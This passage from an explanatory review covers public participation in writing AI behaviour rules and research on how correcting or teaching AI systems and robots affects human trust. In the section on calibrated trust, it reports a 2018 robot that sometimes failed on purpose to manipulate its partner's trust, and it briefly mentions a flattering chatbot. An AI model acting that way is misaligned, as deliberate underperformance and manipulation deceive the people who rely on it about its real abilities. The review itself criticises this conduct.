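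Another drawback of the high threshold is that it excludes contested principles. Participants voted on whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement reached the cut-off, so the constitution includes neither. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among the statements and saw this as a sign of common ground. But selecting for agreement keeps principles that few people oppose, such as honesty and kindness, and leaves out the disputes that Rahwan wanted society to settle.

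The constitution also does not rank its principles. Huang and colleagues left the model to decide between them when they conflict, such as when a reply is more honest but less kind. Democratic AI handles conflict more directly because every sharing rule leaves some players better off and others worse off, and people vote on the whole result.

Neither project let people change one another's minds through discussion. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders. They hope language models could help people discuss their differences before voting.

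### Who sets the question

Developers made many decisions before and after the public voted. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They set the cut-off so that the public version would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. The reason was sensible, but the removal meant that participants could change how the chatbot behaved but not what it was able to do. Huang and colleagues say their method does not cover decisions about how a company runs or governs itself.

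In Democratic AI, the researchers chose the game, the voting system and the rules that the agent had to beat. Koster and colleagues regard choosing the rival rules as a way for people to keep control, and say that human policymakers should decide whether to adopt any rule an agent designs. *HCMD-zero* (2022), a successor, removes the need to choose rival rules for training. It starts with a random sharing rule, and people vote between two games played under it. The agent learns from chance differences between the games, and the next group votes on the improved rule. Tacchetti and colleagues report that about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong rules designed by people. The researchers still chose the game and whom to recruit.

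Voters who have real influence and know that their behaviour will train a system may also act strategically to sway it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the training process may not withstand this. Huang and colleagues told participants that their votes would directly instruct a chatbot, so a well-organised group could have voted strategically.

OpenAI wrote its own account of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, and asked the public to comment on it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. The survey reached beyond the United States and changed a document that the company uses. But OpenAI chose which changes to make, so by Coyne's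 distinction the participants gave the company evidence about public opinion but did not exercise authority over it.

The Americans who wrote the public constitution finished before training began, so they were outside the loop in the narrower sense. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens keep revising the document and that developers align models to each new version. People could then respond to a result such as the refused horror story, if the developers agreed in advance to retrain the model when the public changed its mind.

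## Does giving feedback make people trust the system?

Studies disagree about whether people trust a system more when they correct or teach it. Research on human teams gives some support to the idea, since people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input, but less when the leader asks for it and then ignores it. *Do it my way!* (2023) tested a robot that feeds people and found that the more control its 17 participants had over the robot, the more trust and comfort they reported. However, they were customising the robot, which is different from correcting its mistakes.

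### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images with boxes drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 images, but told participants that an AI system had drawn them. All participants judged whether the boxes in each image were correct, and about half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

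The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who made corrections trusted the system less than people who did not, whether or not its accuracy changed (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections. Giving feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (effect size 0.049). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who made corrections would trust the system less than a random person who did not about 63% of the time. People who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, although everyone saw 18 mistakes.

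The researchers suggest that corrections made the mistakes more memorable, because fixing a box took more time and effort than confirming a correct image. People may also have found the extra work annoying. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also made feedback compulsory, while many products leave it optional.

The study also did not use reinforcement learning. Participants labelled still images instead of guiding an agent's behaviour, and the system did not learn from their corrections. They never saw it improve in a situation it had handled badly.

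### Teaching a robot

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that teaching can increase trust. They randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning appropriate behavior in a healthcare setting. The researchers controlled the robot's progress so that it went from many mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' after the early mistakes. Teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

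Perhaps people expect a robot they are teaching to make mistakes at first, but expect a face detector to work from the start. The robot also became almost flawless, whereas even the face detector that improved got one image in ten wrong.

Teachers can lose trust quickly, though. *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* gave 139 people the experience of teaching robots to prepare food. Their opinions of the robots rose as the robots improved, but even a small error could badly damage trust. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 60 people teach a real robot to recognise objects over five sessions, and trust fell if the robot forgot objects it had learned. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested robots on construction-style tasks and found that people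 became less willing to give a robot work after as few as two errors.

*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) tested this question with actual reinforcement learning. Of 143 adults, 35 trained a small humanoid robot to recognise shapes by telling it whether each choice was right, which took about 15 rounds. The others watched an experimenter train it, heard only that someone had trained it, or knew nothing about its training. Everyone then played a card game in which they gave an answer, heard the robot's answer and could change their own. The robot followed the wrong rule for colours, so people's behaviour in the game could show whether they trusted it too much. A questionnaire also measured their trust.

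The trainers felt they had invested more of themselves in the robot, scoring 3.1 out of 7 compared with 1.5 to 2.1 in the other groups. But this did not affect how much they trusted it. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect as small as the one Honeycutt and colleagues found. Also, the trainers had taught the robot shapes, which gave them no particular reason to believe what it said about colours. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that training a robot greatly increases people's trust in whatever it says.

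### A robot that adopts its partner's priorities

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied what happens when a robot changes its advice to suit its partner. In a simulated mission, 24 students searched 40 sites for threats. At each site, the robot advised the student whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the student made the final decision. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy, but going in without it meant losing 5 points of health if there was a threat.

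Nobody pressed a feedback button. The robot worked out how much each student valued health over time by observing when they followed its advice. A student might follow advice out of trust, even when they would have chosen differently alone, so the robot used the formula

P(follows the advice) = t + (1 − t)p

where t is the student's trust, from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that they would have chosen the same action anyway.

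Suppose the robot advises a student to go in unprotected, and t is 0.5. Without advice, a student who cares mainly about health would go in unprotected 10% of the time, and one who cares mainly about time would do so 90% of the time. The first would reject the robot's advice 45% of the time, and the second 5% of the time. If the robot initially thinks both types are equally likely, a rejection makes it 90% sure that the student puts health first. If the student follows the advice, the robot becomes only 63% sure that they put time first, because the student might have followed it out of trust.

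Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot, without knowing which version they had.

| | Did not learn | Learned but kept its own priorities | Learned and adopted the student's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust questionnaire afterwards (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Times the student followed the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
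| Workload (lower is easier) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in performance were not. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide well without the robot. This also makes the third row a poor measure of reliance, because a robot that recommends what people would do anyway will get more agreement from them even if nobody depends on it. Tarakli's card game avoids this problem by recording each person's answer before they hear the robot's.

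Bhat and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Honeycutt and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. In the face detector study, everyone saw the same number of mistakes, but only some people had to correct them. Bhat and colleagues let every student influence the robot in the same way, but only one version changed its advice in response. Students rejected about 4 of that version's recommendations, compared with 11 or 12 from each of the others. They also had a lower workload with that version, whereas correcting boxes added work. People seem to trust a system more when it serves them better, and may trust it less when they have to correct it without seeing fewer mistakes as a result.

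In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a mismatch between the robot's priorities and its partner's reduced trust only when threats were common. When threats were rare, a very cautious robot could lose the trust of an equally cautious partner, because the simulated partner judged each piece of advice by its outcome. If 30% of sites contain a threat, sending in the vehicle looks like a waste of time at the other 70%.

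### Did the update help?

Feedback can also make an agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people notice when this happens. Their 280 participants watched an agent cross a grid, where it scored points for collecting certain coloured balls and lost points for touching lava. In each of five rounds, participants marked moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The system then chose the ready-made policy that matched the most corrections.

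A policy that fits corrections from one board may do badly on others. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards.

The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given feedback, and another saw them on a random board. The third saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a *salient contrast*.

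When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the salient contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board again. Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people tending to assume that their feedback helped, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. People may also have seen misleading evidence, because an update that is worse overall can look better on a single board.

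Seeing the same board helped people judge the agent's performance on that board. When an update was beneficial, they were right 89.8% of the time with the same board and 77.7% with the salient contrast. They also rated the same-board demonstration higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). A designer who relied on such ratings could therefore choose the demonstration that was worse at revealing harmful updates.

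Salient contrasts are hard to find outside a game. The researchers knew the correct scoring rule, so they could calculate which board to show, but a hospital has no such rule for considerate behaviour. Showing only the largest difference can also mislead people. If an update loses 1 point on each of 17 boards and gains 10 on the eighteenth, people shown only the eighteenth will see a gain, although the total has fallen by 7. Designers could instead show several situations in which the two policies act differently.

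### Why calibrated trust matters more than high trust

After the last round, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a game for a cash bonus. Those who had seen salient contrasts chose the agent most often, though the difference was statistically significant only against the random-board group. This was also the only group in which those who chose the agent had better agents than those who didn't, so the group's trust was better calibrated.

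Suppose the hospital robot makes 95% of ordinary deliveries on time, but only 50% when the corridors are crowded. Crowded periods account for 30% of deliveries. A nurse makes 80% of deliveries on time in either case.

| What the nurse gives the robot | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Everything | 81.5% |
| A random 70% of deliveries | 81% |
| The ordinary deliveries only, also 70% | 90.5% |

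In the last two rows, she relies on the robot equally often and might get the same trust score on a questionnaire, but in the last row she knows when to rely on it. High trust in every situation gains her only 1.5 percentage points.

Distrust can be dangerous too. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a rise in accidents after train operators switched off automatic alarms they didn't trust. But users' approval of a flattering chatbot showed that raising trust for its own sake is a poor goal. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that maximising trust does not always lead to the best teamwork. Its robot planned its actions using an estimate of its partner's trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust that trust. This may stop people from relying on a robot too much, but it deceives them about what the robot can do. Showing people a robot's real failures, as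 Solomon and colleagues did, gives the same warning without deceiving them.

Robots can also signal what they are doing while sharing control with a person. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), sparse visual signals raised average trust ratings from 4.56 to 5.52 on a sorting task and from 4.40 to 5.28 on a shelving task. Only the increase on the sorting task was statistically significant, but the increases were so similar that the signals may well have helped on both tasks. The ratings alone do not show whether people relied on the robot at the right moments.

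Trust also affects how people train a robot. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that people choose between instructing a robot and evaluating its actions partly based on how much they have come to trust it. A teacher who trusts a robot too much may therefore give it the wrong kind of help.

### How an agent can weigh its teachers

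An agent may also need to decide how far to trust the people who teach it. In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) describe a system in which several trainers say whether an action was the best one available. The system gives each trainer a trust score, which estimates how likely their feedback is to be right:

P = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

Here α is the evidence that the trainer has been right, and β is the evidence that they have been wrong. New trainers start at 0.5.

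Suppose a nurse has α = 8 and β = 0, which gives her a score of 0.9. Two colleagues each have α = 5 and β = 3, so they score 0.6. The nurse approves of the robot's decision to wait for a visitor, and her colleagues disapprove. The system then does the following:

1. It applies Bayes' rule, treating the votes as independent evidence. The odds in favour of approval are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 80%.
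2. It takes a vote weighted by the scores. Approval gets 0.9 out of 2.1, or 43%.
3. It combines the two results, relying more on Bayes' rule as evidence about the trainers builds up. With this much evidence, Bayes' rule has a weight of 0.8, and the combined probability is 72.6%.
4. It gives the robot a positive reward. It then adds the gap between 72.6% and 27.4%, about 0.45, to the nurse's α and to each colleague's β.

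A simple majority vote would have given the robot a negative reward. The system also stores the feedback so that it does not need new votes every time the same situation arises. It is more likely to collect votes again if the earlier ones were close.

In a grid game with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent learned about 90% of the best solution, compared with about 70% with a single trainer. Asking for feedback after every action required about ten times as much input and did not produce a better policy. However, all the trainers were simulated, and their mistakes were independent. Real colleagues may share a misconception, and applying Bayes' rule as if their mistakes were independent would then give their agreement too much weight.

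The system never learns the correct answer, so it scores each trainer by agreement with the others. This is reasonable if there is a correct answer and most trainers are better than chance, but it is unfair when people want different things. In Coyne's terms, the method suits experts but not representatives. Suppose five new trainers judge how closely the robot passes people. Four approve of a close pass, and a patient on crutches disapproves. After two such votes, her score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, and under Bayes' rule her disapproval then counts as evidence that the pass was good.

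A robot that asks a passer-by for directions has only one source of advice and no record of that person's past advice. Dorbala, Srinivasan and Bera (2020), in *Can a Robot Trust You?*, therefore had their robot score how confident the person sounded. A clear direction scores 1. The robot multiplies the score by 0.5 if the speaker hesitates, by 0.75 if they correct themselves, and by 0.5 if they use words such as "probably". A direction with all three signs of doubt scores 0.19.

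The robot learned in simulated corridors which way to turn, when to ask for help and how much to trust people's directions. Too little trust makes it waste time asking one person after another, and too much makes it follow bad directions. Its reward included a bonus for following directions and a penalty for any gap between its trust level and the speaker's score. The robot's trust settled at about 0.5, the average score of the simulated people.

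This shows that the robot learned how confident people sounded, which is what the reward encouraged, but it doesn't show that confident people gave better directions. A staff member who hesitates in a second language may know the way when a confident visitor doesn't. The robot could test whether confident people gave better directions by recording which directions led to the right door. It can't check a patient's request to keep further away like this, because she is telling it what she wants.
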